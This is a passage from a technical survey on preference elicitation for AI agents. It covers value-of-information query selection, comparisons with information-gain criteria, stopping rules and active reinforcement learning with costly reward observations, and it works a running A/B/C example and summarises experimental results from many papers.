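where Bᵢ is the highest return under candidate i among the policies already in the query. A new policy gets credit wherever it beats the existing ones. It loses nothing where it does worse, because the person would then pick something else.

In the A/B/C example, the agent starts with C. Adding A gains 7 under the first candidate and nothing under the second, or 3.5 on average. Adding B also gains 3.5 on average, so the agent offers C with either A or B.

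To find the best addition in a larger problem, the agent solves an optimisation problem. Its main variables, x(s, a), are the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, and the return under each candidate is linear in them. Linear constraints ensure that these variables describe a possible policy by requiring the expected visits to each state to equal the expected arrivals there, plus one for the start state.

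If the credit could be negative, this would be an ordinary linear program. Because it can't, each candidate also needs a switch zᵢ, which is either 0 or 1, and a credit yᵢ. The agent maximises Σᵢ b(i) yᵢ subject to these limits:

- if zᵢ = 1, yᵢ can be at most G(π, i) − Bᵢ;
- if zᵢ = 0, yᵢ can be at most 0.

This is a mixed integer linear program, for which standard solvers exist. In effect, the solver chooses which group of candidates the new policy will serve and finds the best policy for that group. The computation grows polynomially with the number of states and actions but, in the worst case, combinatorially with the number of candidates.

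Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that each policy in the set with the highest EUS is optimal for the mean reward function of some subset of the candidates. The person picks each policy only under certain candidates, so its contribution to EUS depends only on its returns under those. If another policy had a better average return across them, swapping it in would raise the EUS. A policy that the person would never pick can be an exception, but replacing it doesn't lower the EUS. Here A is optimal for the first candidate, B for the second and C for both together. With ten candidates there are only 1,023 subsets to consider, however many policies there are.

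### How good is the greedy query?

The method is greedy, because it makes the best addition at each step without looking ahead. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that a query built this way achieves at least

1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

of the highest possible EUS, and therefore of the highest possible EPU. That is 75% for two options and about 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%. The guarantee follows from diminishing returns: an option never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller part of that set. Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best set.

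The guarantee assumes that no return is negative. In the running example, greedy construction offers C and A, for an EUS of 6.5, only 65% of the possible 10. Adding 6 to every return makes them all non-negative without changing the problem, and raises the score to 12.5 out of 16, or 78%.

The percentage also applies to the total return rather than the value of information. If every return were 100 higher, the best query would have an EPU of 110, and 75% of that is 82.5, which is less than the 103 the agent could get without asking anything. Cohn states the guarantee for the value of information, but Viappiani and Boutilier's proof covers only the total.

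Diminishing returns do give a weaker guarantee for the value of information. The first policy already earns what the agent would get without asking, and each of the other k − 1 additions closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. The query is worth at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^(k−1) of the best query's value, which is half for k = 2 and approaches 63% as k grows. This holds even when some returns are negative. With a choice between C and A, the agent gains exactly half of the available 7 if it carries out the person's pick, but all 7 if it updates its belief and switches to B when the person picks C.

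An agent can also improve a greedy query with the replacement step from the proof, which turns C and A into B and A. Viappiani and Boutilier repeat this step until the score stops rising, and find that it usually gives near-optimal sets faster than greedy construction. In an MDP, each replacement only requires planning with the updated mean reward function. However, the procedure can get stuck. If it starts with C alone, it returns C alone, and the agent learns nothing from a choice with one option.

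### From policies to short trajectories

A policy specifies an action for every state, so few people could compare two of them directly. People could more easily compare short trajectories, which are sequences of a few states and actions from the same starting point. But a short trajectory is not a complete plan, so the guarantee for greedy construction doesn't apply to trajectories.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use query projection, a method from Cohn's dissertation. The robot first works out which policy query it would most like to ask. It then looks for the question it can actually ask whose answer best predicts how the person would have answered the first one. Formally, if q* is the ideal query, the robot picks the askable query q that minimises the conditional entropy

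H(q* | q) = −Σⱼ P(j) Σₘ P(m | j) log P(m | j),

where j is an answer to q and m is an answer to q*. Suppose the ideal question is whether the person prefers A or B, and each answer is equally likely. An askable question that settles the matter leaves 0 bits of uncertainty. One that predicts the answer 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits, and an irrelevant one leaves a full bit. The robot ignores any other uncertainty about the reward function, unlike a robot that asks whatever would tell it most about the objective overall.

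To produce trajectories, the robot takes each policy in the ideal query and finds the candidates under which that policy beats the others. It chooses one of these candidates, finds the best policy for it and simulates the first few steps from a possible starting state. It repeats this for many starting states and uses the state that leaves the least expected uncertainty about the ideal query. (The paper describes the robot as maximising this uncertainty, which contradicts the paper's definition of the closest query.) The robot doesn't show the first steps of the greedy policies themselves, because a policy like C, which is best for an average of candidates, may look unlike anything the person would want.

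The person then picks the trajectory closest to what they would do. Zhang and colleagues do not ask which trajectory earns the most reward, because the person may want to head for a distant reward that a short trajectory does not reach.

Cohn found that projection chose near-optimal questions when the askable questions covered a balanced range and included some of high value. If none of them provides much information about the ideal query, even the closest one won't help.

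### Collecting rocks and driving

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated robot collecting rocks. The robot starts in the middle of the southern edge of a grid 5 squares wide and 30 long, and can move north, north-east or north-west. In 5% of moves it goes in one of those three directions at random. The rocks are in random places, and the robot has five or ten equally likely candidate reward functions. Each candidate gives a positive reward for a different group of rocks and −1 for all the others.

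The team used three versions of the rewards. In the first, every wanted rock is worth 1. In the second, wanted rocks are worth 2 under half of the candidates and 1 under the rest. In the third, they are worth 5 under one candidate and 1 under the others, so the best question separates that candidate from the rest.

The first experiment compared ways of choosing between two policies with ten candidates. Greedy construction produced queries worth about as much as the optimal ones, in far less time. A simpler method drew random subsets of candidates, found the best policy for the mean of each, and kept the best query it drew. Greedy construction always beat this method with 10 draws. In the third version, greedy construction also beat it with 50 draws, because random sampling seldom produced a policy that collected the few valuable rocks.

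In the second experiment, which tested the trajectory questions, the team compared projection with two earlier methods. One chooses the question expected to change the robot's belief the most, and the other shows trajectories that are as far apart as possible. With two options per question, projection produced more valuable questions than either method, and its lead was larger in the second and third versions, where some distinctions mattered more than others.

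The lead shrank as the number of options grew relative to the number of candidates. With many options, almost any sensible question identifies what the person wants, so careful selection matters less. Trajectories also became a poorer substitute for policies. With ten candidates and eight options, the robot had trouble finding eight trajectories from one starting state that revealed as much as a choice between eight policies. Projection took somewhat longer to compute than the two earlier methods, but a question that is easier to answer may be worth a few extra seconds.

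Projection still did best when the robot could ask a few questions, but its advantage disappeared as the number of questions grew. With ten equally likely candidates, four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the true one if each rules out about half of those remaining. The belief-change method came close to this strategy. When the number of questions approached the number of candidates, every method except random questioning found the person's true preferences.

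The team also tried a driving simulation with five candidate objectives: avoid other cars, hit them, change lanes just before hitting them, avoid them while preferring the leftmost lane, or avoid them while preferring the rightmost lane. The most important thing to learn was whether the person wanted a collision, so a good question would compare a trajectory that hit the car ahead with one that passed it. The method that maximised distance instead compared the leftmost trajectory with the rightmost, although both avoided the car. Projection did as well as the greedy policy query. The belief-change method did worse with two options but caught up with more.

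### When people choose the wrong option

In all these tests, the simulated person answered truthfully and the robot knew exactly how they chose. Real people make mistakes, and Viappiani and Boutilier show that the effect on their theorem depends on the kind of mistake. If every option except the best has the same small chance of being picked by accident, a shortlist that has the highest EUS of any with up to k options is still an optimal question. In the A/B/C example, if the person is right 80% of the time, offering A and B scores 6.8 on both measures.

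The equivalence is only approximate in the more common logistic model, in which people are more likely to confuse options of similar value. The probability of picking an option worth u is proportional to e^(γu), so a higher γ means fewer mistakes. These examples from their paper use γ = 3:

| Values of the two options | Chance of picking the worse one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 5% | 0.047 |
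| 1 and 0.99 | 49% | 0.005 |
| 0.66 and 0.33 | 27% | 0.089 |

Mistakes become more common as options get closer in value, but each mistake then loses less. For two options, the expected loss is never more than about 0.279/γ, or 0.093 here. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best shortlist's EPU is within this amount of the best question's. Astudillo and colleagues derive a bound with the same constant.

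That guarantee means little when answers are very noisy. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, with γ = 1 and utilities between 0 and 1, the best shortlist was worth only 0.005 as a question. The best question was worth 0.020. Its two options were more extreme and worse to carry out, but the person was less likely to confuse them. Without noise, the best question would have been worth 0.124.

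As before, asking can do harm if the agent is wrong about how people choose. Suppose it offers A and C, and the person always picks C because it looks safe. The agent concludes that the second candidate is true and carries out B, for an average return of 2 instead of the 3 it could have had from C. The agent would avoid this loss by carrying out the person's pick, but it would then give up the extra value of updating its belief.

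*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tests an assistant under some mismatch of this kind. The assistant uses a language model to propose possible intentions, questions and actions, then simulates the user's answers to estimate what each question is worth. The simulated user who answered its questions followed a different model from the one used for these estimates. In household planning tasks, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a system fine-tuned to ask for clarification, and asked about a fifth as many questions. However, both user models were prompted language models, so real people might have differed more from what the assistant expected.

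## Why not ask whatever reduces uncertainty most?

To choose a question by its value, an agent has to work out what it would do after every possible answer. A simpler rule is to ask the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the objective most. Much of the work on robots that learn from people's choices uses some version of this rule. The rule often leads to good questions, but a robot following it can use up a person's patience on questions whose answers would never change what it does.

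### Measuring an answer in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a belief b over candidate reward functions, it is

H(b) = −Σᵢ b(i) log₂ b(i).

This is 1 bit for two equally likely candidates and 0 for an agent that is certain. The expected information gain (EIG) of a query q is the expected fall in entropy once the agent has the answer:

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σⱼ P(j) H(b(· | j)).

Statisticians also call this the mutual information between the answer and the reward function. The formula doesn't include how the answer would change the agent's return, so the agent can score a question without planning.

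For the likelihood of each answer in a choice between two options x and y, the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the two-option case of the logistic model of noisy choice. If candidate i is true, the person picks x with probability

P(x | i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[G(x, i) − G(y, i)])).

Here β measures how reliable the person is. In the A/B/C problem, with C worth 3, the returns of A and B differ by 16 under either candidate. Someone who chooses correctly between them 80% of the time has a β of about 0.087. The same person would choose correctly between A and C only 65% or 69% of the time, depending on which candidate is true, because their returns are closer.

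Now suppose the agent is also unsure whether its owner prefers blue or green for a wall the agent will never paint, and considers each equally likely.

| Question | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green, always answered correctly | 1 bit | 0 |
| A or B, always answered correctly | 1 bit | 7 |
| A or B, answered correctly 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 3.8 |
| A or C, same 80% person | 0.08 bits | 1.7 |
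| A or B, answered correctly 55% of the time | 0.007 bits | 0 |

An agent that maximizes information gain will choose a perfect answer about the wall over asking the person who is right 80% of the time about A and B. The answer about the wall provides more than three times as much information but doesn't improve the agent's decision. Information gain and value of information mostly agree when every question is about the same two candidates, as in the last four rows.

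Information gain does limit how much an answer can be worth. If no two returns in the problem differ by more than R, an answer with an expected information gain of I nats (a bit is about 0.69 nats) is worth at most R√(2I). This is because an answer can help only by changing the belief, and Pinsker's inequality limits how far a given amount of information can change it on average. For the 80% answer about A and B, the limit is 9.9. A question that reveals almost nothing therefore can't be worth much compared with R. The bound is only an upper limit, though, so high information gain doesn't guarantee that a question is worth anything.

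### From belief change to easier questions

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, kept a belief over policies instead of over reward functions. Their agent showed two short trajectories from the same starting point to a simulated expert, which picked the one closer to the target behaviour. They tried two ways of choosing the pair. Query by disagreement draws two policies from the belief and shows what each would do, provided they behave differently enough. Expected belief change considers many such pairs and picks the one whose answer should shift the most probability between policies.

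In a task where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, 50 questions chosen for how much they were expected to change the learner's beliefs worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Random pairs of trajectories in that task were often hard to tell apart. Careful selection made little difference in two other tasks. A two-link robot learned a handstand from 25 random questions, and the bicycle in a balancing task started so close to upright that almost any pair of trajectories showed which policy was better.

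Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, studied a simulated car whose reward function could take a continuous range of forms. Their system designs its own pairs of driving trajectories and asks about the pair that should remove the most "volume" from the belief. To find the volume, the system multiplies the probability of each candidate by the likelihood of the answer, as in Bayes' rule, but leaves out the final division. The probabilities then sum to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume removed. Its expected size is

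1 − Σⱼ P(j)².

The car learned the desired reward function faster this way than with methods that did not choose or design their questions.

However, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in the criterion in *Asking Easy Questions*. The expected volume removed depends only on how likely each answer is, so it is highest whenever the robot thinks all the answers are equally likely. Showing the same trajectory twice achieves this, because the person can only pick at random. In the A/B/C problem, the robot would expect to remove a volume of ½ by offering A and B to someone who is always right, by offering them to someone who is right 80% of the time, or by offering A twice, even though the information gains are 1, 0.28 and 0 bits respectively. Volume removal had worked in practice because the optimisation usually stopped at a locally best question before it found a trivial one.

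Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume with information gain, which takes no longer to compute. They rewrote it as

EIG(q) = H(answer) − Σᵢ b(i) H(answer | i).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew what the person wanted, because the person may find it hard to choose. Subtracting the second term favours questions that people can answer confidently. In the paper's example, a robot does not know how fast to reach for a plate and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Under volume removal, the robot asks the person to compare 4.9 with 5.1. This splits the range in half, but the person cannot tell the two speeds apart.

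Fifteen people tested both methods in two simulated tasks, and twelve tested them with a real robot. They answered 15 questions from each method and rated the information-gain questions as easier. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions. But easy questions are not always useful, and the very easy question about the wall is an example.

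### Value and uncertainty compared directly

Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) tested a value-based method against one that reduces uncertainty in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*. The agent could ask what its operator would do in any state, including states the agent might never reach. The value-based method chose the question with the highest value of information, which it calculated by replanning with the mean reward function for each possible answer. The other method, active sampling, asked about the state where the agent was least sure what the operator would do.

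The first test used a grid of 441 squares and 2,500 candidate reward functions. The value-based method always did best on the first question, as it should, because no other method can have a higher expected return after a single answer. Results over five questions depended on the discount factor:

- At 0.2, active sampling did no better than random questions. Only rewards near the start mattered much, but active sampling ignored how soon the agent would need each answer.
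- At 0.99, active sampling overtook the value-based method on the fourth and fifth questions. Each method chose one question at a time, so neither was sure to find the best sequence.
- At 0.999, the value-based method led again. The agent would spend nearly all its time near the goal, so this method asked about that area instead of the hazards on the way.

In a driving simulation, active sampling scored each question about 200 times faster than the value-based method. When both methods had the same time to choose a single question, active sampling found better ones under the shortest limits, but the value-based method did better once the limit reached about three seconds. Cohn and colleagues also tried a hybrid, in which active sampling narrowed 16 random questions to a shortlist and the value-based method chose from it. The hybrid matched or beat both methods at every time limit.

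Melo and Lopes, in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later cited the heavy computation as a drawback of the value-based method. (They describe it as seeking the largest gain of information, although it seeks the largest gain in return.)

### Reducing only the uncertainty that matters

An agent can also keep measuring uncertainty but ignore the part that doesn't affect its decision. In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) list the hypotheses under which each possible decision would succeed. The agent asks questions until one decision suits every hypothesis it has not ruled out. For example, if someone would be happy with any horror film, the agent does not need to ask which one they like best. Finding the shortest sequence of questions is NP-hard, but the paper gives a greedy algorithm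 and a limit on how many more questions it needs on average. The method assumes that each hypothesis determines the answer to every question and that a decision either succeeds or fails.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, handle noisy answers and decisions that differ by degree. Their method, IDRL, works as follows:

1. The agent draws several reward functions from its belief and finds a good policy for each. These are the policies that could plausibly be optimal.
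2. It picks the two policies π₁ and π₂ whose difference in return it is least sure of, by maximising H(G(π₁) − G(π₂)).
3. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain about that difference.
4. It updates its belief and repeats the process. When it has no more questions to ask, it plans with the mean reward function.

If the belief is Gaussian, the second step picks the pair of policies whose difference in value has the greatest variance. This variance is dᵀΣd, where d = w(π₁) − w(π₂) is the difference between the two policies' expected discounted visits to each state, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards. A state that both policies visit equally often, after discounting, has a zero in d, so uncertainty about its reward adds nothing to the variance.

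In the paper's example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know, and it has time for only four steps. Two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn. A robot designed to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four.

The largest improvement came in two simulated tasks where a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of the robot's movement. The table gives the regret after 20 ratings.

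| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, plausible policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, plausible policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions by ordinary information gain worked no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions along the whole corridor. IDRL first selected questions about clips near the starting point, then about clips farther along the corridor as the robot learned to go further. Its estimate of the reward function was more accurate where accuracy affected the policy, though not necessarily overall. IDRL took about 40 hours of computation, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

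The results were closer in other experiments. In a driving simulation, IDRL had only a small lead over ordinary information gain. In standard movement tasks with neural-network reward models, IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions in a few tasks.

IDRL would never select a question about the colour of the wall, but it can still overrate a question. In the A/B/C problem, it would compare only A and B, because C is not the best option under either candidate. If C returned 9.9 instead of 3, a perfect answer would be worth only 0.1, but IDRL would give the question the same score.

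The same idea works when the agent asks for demonstrations. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bajgar, Gould and colleagues let an agent choose the state in which an expert shows it what to do. For every action in every state, the agent considers whether that action would beat its current choice by more than a set tolerance. It then asks for the demonstration from which it expects to learn the most about these comparisons. The team tested this method against choosing demonstrations by information gain about the reward function itself.

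On a grid of 100 squares with only two possible starting points, the comparison-based method reached zero regret by the 50th demonstration, ahead of the reward-based one. On a grid of 64 squares where the agent could start anywhere, the two methods did about equally well. When the agent can start anywhere, few squares have rewards it can safely ignore.

Bajgar and colleagues also tested an older method in which the agent asks for demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. It failed completely in a grid with a "jail" square that no action can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert picks at random, and the agent kept asking for demonstrations from the jail. Like volume removal, this method doesn't distinguish randomness in the answer from something the agent could learn.

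*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) takes a similar approach in medicine. A clinician compares pairs of patient outcomes, and the system chooses each pair for its information gain about the share of patients with given characteristics for whom treatment is preferable. That share alone determines the best treatment policy and its regret.

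### Recent results with information gain

A better estimate of the reward function does not always produce much better behaviour. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) uses ten simulated users to test a method that designs new environments for its questions. Compared with the best alternative, the method cut the error in the estimated reward by 84% in a gridworld and by 97% in a task based on street maps. Policy accuracy improved by only 5 percentage points and 1 percentage point, respectively. In the map task, accuracy was already 90% before the first question, because the reward function strongly favoured reaching the destination.

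Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider wearable robots that assist a person's movement. Each question is slow to answer, because the person has to try a new control setting for about two minutes and then compare it with the last one. The setting's effect on the person is also unknown in advance, so the robot may choose a comparison that would be very informative, but the setting may not produce the expected effect.

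Their method, boundary lookahead, therefore predicts what the robot would learn from each setting about the person's body and preferences. It considers a group of other settings that the person might find about as good as the last one. It then chooses the trial that should leave the least to learn from comparisons with that group. In a simulation with 30 users and eight kinds of outcome, the team counted how many comparisons each method needed before it mispredicted only 10% of preferences.

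| How the robot chose its questions | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| Information gain about preferences | 563 |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 |

If each question takes two minutes, boundary lookahead would save about 18 hours compared with random questions. Many of the questions went toward resolving near-ties. When the test set excluded the closest comparisons, boundary lookahead reached the same error rate after about 50 questions. Choosing questions by information gain became less useful as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more comparisons than choosing at random.

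But after 1,000 comparisons, information gain led to a final control setting about as good as boundary lookahead's. Boundary lookahead did better when the team restricted some of the controls and had each method choose again using what it had learned. Park and Collins have not yet tested their method on people.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) keeps ordinary information gain but changes the belief it starts from. A robot often begins with a few demonstrations, and the people giving them rarely attend to everything. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget about the distance to a person nearby. A standard robot would take this as evidence that the distance doesn't matter, and would have to use its first questions to correct the mistake.

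The team's robot first sorts the task's features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations covered well, discards what it learned about features that they neglected, and assumes that irrelevant objects have almost no effect on the reward. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so it asks about those when it chooses questions by information gain.

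Averaged over 20 simulated set-ups, this change improved the reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest average gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the change also improved the reward after ten questions, and telling people which feature to concentrate on helped further. In that study, the robot had the correct grouping of features. In the simulations, it sometimes put a well-covered feature in the neglected group, and so started with a worse policy.

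### Where information gain has the advantage

Information gain is often the only practical choice when planning takes a lot of computation. It is still hard to calculate for a neural network with very many parameters, because the agent has to sample from its belief about them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a sampling method that makes information gain practical for such networks.

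Information gain also does not depend on a particular task. Lindner and colleagues note that IDRL aims for a good policy in one environment and may not be the best way to learn a reward function for use in others. If the owner might later ask the robot to paint the wall, the answer about blue or green could be useful. But the results with restricted controls show that ordinary information gain is not always the best preparation for a new problem.

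The rock-collecting tests showed that the choice of criterion matters less when the agent can ask many questions. Information gain can then even do better than a myopic value calculation. Suppose each answer about A and B is 55% accurate. A single answer is worth nothing, because the agent would still choose C, so a myopic agent would have no reason to ask the first question. But two independent answers agree 50.5% of the time. When they do, the agent's belief in one candidate rises to about 60% and the favoured option is worth 3.58. The pair is therefore worth about 0.3.

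If any errors in the answers are independent, information gain doesn't have this problem, because the robot can't learn more from an answer after hearing others than it would have learned from that answer alone. Bıyık and colleagues use this property to show that choosing one question at a time works reasonably well. The robot needs at most about 2.3 times as many questions as the best possible sequence to learn 90% as much.

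## When should an agent stop asking and act?

If the number of questions is limited, an agent must stop asking when it reaches the limit. Without a limit, it must decide after every answer whether another question is worth asking. The simplest rule is to find the question with the highest value of information minus query cost. If that difference is positive, the agent asks the question. Otherwise, it acts on its current belief.

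Write V₀(b) for the best expected return from acting now with belief b, bⱼ for the belief after answer j, and c(q) for the cost of question q. The agent asks if some question satisfies

Σⱼ P(j) V₀(bⱼ) − V₀(b) > c(q).

In the A/B/C problem with C worth 3, an answer from someone who is right 80% of the time is worth 3.8, so the agent should ask if the question costs less than that. If the answer is "the first", a second opinion from someone equally reliable, whose errors are independent, is worth only 0.32. If the second person agrees, the agent is 94% confident in the first candidate. A third opinion is then worth nothing, because the agent would choose A even if the third person disagreed, so it stops asking.

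This rule is myopic, so the agent may stop asking too soon: a question that isn't worth asking alone may be worth asking as the first of several. But if its probabilities and costs are accurate, the agent never asks when it would do better to act, because it asks only when asking one question and then acting is better than acting now.

### Questions as actions

To take later questions into account, an agent can treat the whole conversation as a POMDP. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, sets this up for a system that makes one decision on a user's behalf. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The system's actions are its questions and its possible decisions. A question has a cost and changes only the belief, while a decision ends the process and pays its expected return. The value of a belief is then

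V(b) = max { V₀(b), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σⱼ P(j) V(bⱼ) ] }.

Replacing V(bⱼ) on the right with V₀(bⱼ), and ignoring discounting, gives back the one-step rule.

The A/B/C problem is small enough to solve exactly. Suppose the agent can consult as many people as it likes, each right 55% of the time, with independent errors. Its belief depends only on the lead, which is the number of answers for one candidate minus the number for the other. The best policy is either to keep asking until the lead reaches some threshold or not to ask at all.

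| Cost per question | Lead at which the agent acts | Belief in the favoured candidate | Average number of questions | Expected return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 | 80% | 42.4 | 4.73 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 69% | 15.2 | 3.52 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 65% | 8.8 | 3.02 |
| 0.20 | takes C at once | 50% | 0 | 3 |

Asking until the agent is 80% sure would be the right rule only for the first row.

Few problems are this simple. Boutilier's system asks whether the user would prefer some outcome for certain or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst otherwise. There are infinitely many questions, because l can be any number from 0 to 1. The belief also covers infinitely many utility functions, so POMDP algorithms for finite problems don't apply. Storing the belief gets harder too, because each noisy answer can split every piece of it in two, giving up to 2ᵗ pieces after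 t questions.

Boutilier approximated the value of each type of question with a quadratic function, which the system learned in advance by applying the equation above to many sample beliefs. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of this training took 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each update took nearly eight times as long. The trained system chose a question in a few hundredths of a second, but because the approximation was loose, the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

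Faster computers shorten the training, but the number of possible conversations still grows exponentially with their length. An assistant that can ask anything in ordinary language also has no fixed list of questions to compare. Exact solutions are practical mainly in small, closed problems. For example, *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) computes the best sequence of questions for identifying an item in a table when every answer is certain. The paper uses this sequence as a benchmark for language models rather than as a method for everyday conversations.

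### Why one question can look worthless

In the 55% example, a myopic agent never asks, however small the penalty per question, because a single answer is worth nothing. Two answers together are worth about 0.295, so asking both questions is worthwhile if the penalty per question is below about 0.148. With a penalty of 0.05, the myopic agent gets 3 and an agent following the full solution gets 4.73.

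The myopic agent can also stop too soon after a good start. When the people it asks are right 80% of the time, it stops once one answer leads by two, because the next reply can't change its decision. After subtracting 0.1 for each question, its average return is 8.76. Waiting for a lead of four would raise this to 9.28.

Boutilier gives an example in which the answers can be reliable. Six outcomes form a ring, and the user likes two neighbouring ones, but the system doesn't know which. For each neighbouring pair, one decision produces one of the two outcomes at random. That decision is worth about 0.95 if the user likes both outcomes, 0.5 if the user likes one and 0.05 if the user likes neither. A seventh decision guarantees a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

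Suppose the system asks about one outcome and learns that the user likes it. Two pairs are still possible, so the best gamble has an expected return of (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, and the safe outcome remains the better choice. A negative answer leaves even more pairs possible. Since neither answer would change the choice, the myopic system asks nothing. But after a positive answer, a question about a neighbouring outcome would identify the pair and raise the expected return to 0.95. Because each question subtracts only 0.02 from the return, Boutilier's sequential system does ask.

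In a related result, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, a small amount of information has zero marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain this using an index θ of how informative a signal is, where θ = 0 means no information. If the signal's probabilities change smoothly with θ, and the best response to each signal moves smoothly away from the best uninformed action, the value of the information has a slope of zero at θ = 0. This is because slightly better information changes the action only slightly, and small changes near the best action make almost no difference to the return.

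Information that is useful at all must then have increasing returns over some range. If every unit has the same price, people will buy a substantial amount or none. The effect is even stronger in the A/B/C problem, where the agent has only three options and the answers have zero value until they are right 56.25% of the time.

The result can fail when two actions tie for best without information. If C returns 1 instead of 3, A and B tie at 2, and any evidence breaks the tie. An answer that is right 55% of the time is then worth 0.8. The result also depends on how information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that the value of information never has increasing returns under one natural measure, but almost always has them over some range under another.

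Whether people admit doubt can matter as much as how often they are right. Someone who knows the true candidate 10% of the time and guesses the rest of the time is right 55% of the time. If they always name a candidate, their answer is worth nothing in the original problem. If they say "I don't know" instead of guessing, their answer is worth 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, which gives even a myopic agent a reason to ask.

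### Paying to see rewards

An agent may also gather information about its objective while it acts. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), an agent receives a reward at every step but sees it only if it incurs a query cost c. For example, measuring each patient's outcome in a clinical trial could require an expensive test. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including rewards it never sees, minus its total query costs.

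The simplest version is a bandit problem, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among several options, or arms, with unknown average rewards. Over n rounds, its expected regret is

E[ Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ) ],

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 otherwise. The best strategy is to pay for some number of rounds and then stop for good. If the agent doesn't look, it starts the next round with the same information and one round fewer in which to use it, so looking can't have become more worthwhile.

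In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent that tries the slightly worse of two arms loses only the small difference between their rewards. If each observation carries a penalty c, the agent loses c each time it compares the arms, however close they are. Its worst-case regret over n rounds then grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when rewards are visible.

A myopic agent tends to stop paying too early, because one more observation rarely changes which arm looks best. An exact solution is usually out of reach: for two arms with yes-or-no rewards and 10,000 rounds, the number of possible beliefs is of the order of 10¹⁶. Krueger and colleagues therefore propose the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates the number m of observations it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. It pays only if

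c × m < α × (expected regret from committing to the best arm now),

where α is a setting that controls how readily it pays. In simulations with query costs of 2 and 50, this method never quite beat the alternatives, but its performance held up better when the cost changed.

In an MDP, the agent should also consider which rewards its policy can affect. Every chess game begins from the same position, so learning the reward for being there can't improve anyone's play. The agent can observe transitions without asking, so it may do well to find out where its actions lead before it asks about rewards.

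Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of knowing the reward for one action in one state in two ways. The greedy estimate gives that reward to the agent as it is now and calculates how much better its policy becomes. It ignores anything the agent might learn later. The omniscient estimate starts with an agent that knows all the other rewards and calculates what this last one would add. In either case, the agent pays to see the reward up to

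N = k × E × VOI / c

times, where E is the number of episodes left and k controls its eagerness to ask.

Krueger and colleagues tested both estimates over 4,096 episodes. In a corridor with a fork at the end, only the last two states were worth querying, and the value-based methods did better than methods that queried every state the same number of times. In a simple chain of ten states, the value-based methods collected more reward but queried too often, and methods that simulated several query limits and picked the best did better overall. Never querying also did remarkably well in the chain when the query cost was high. Krueger and colleagues describe these experiments as limited, and the results don't establish a best method.

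### Rewards that stay hidden

Later work drops the assumption that the agent can always get an observation by giving up some reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies monitored MDPs, in which a separate process called a monitor controls when the agent can see its rewards. The monitor might depend on a battery-powered device or on a human expert's location. In one example, pressing a button turns the monitor on, and the agent loses some reward while the monitor is on. Once the agent knows where the reward is, it should leave the monitor off and collect the reward without seeing it.

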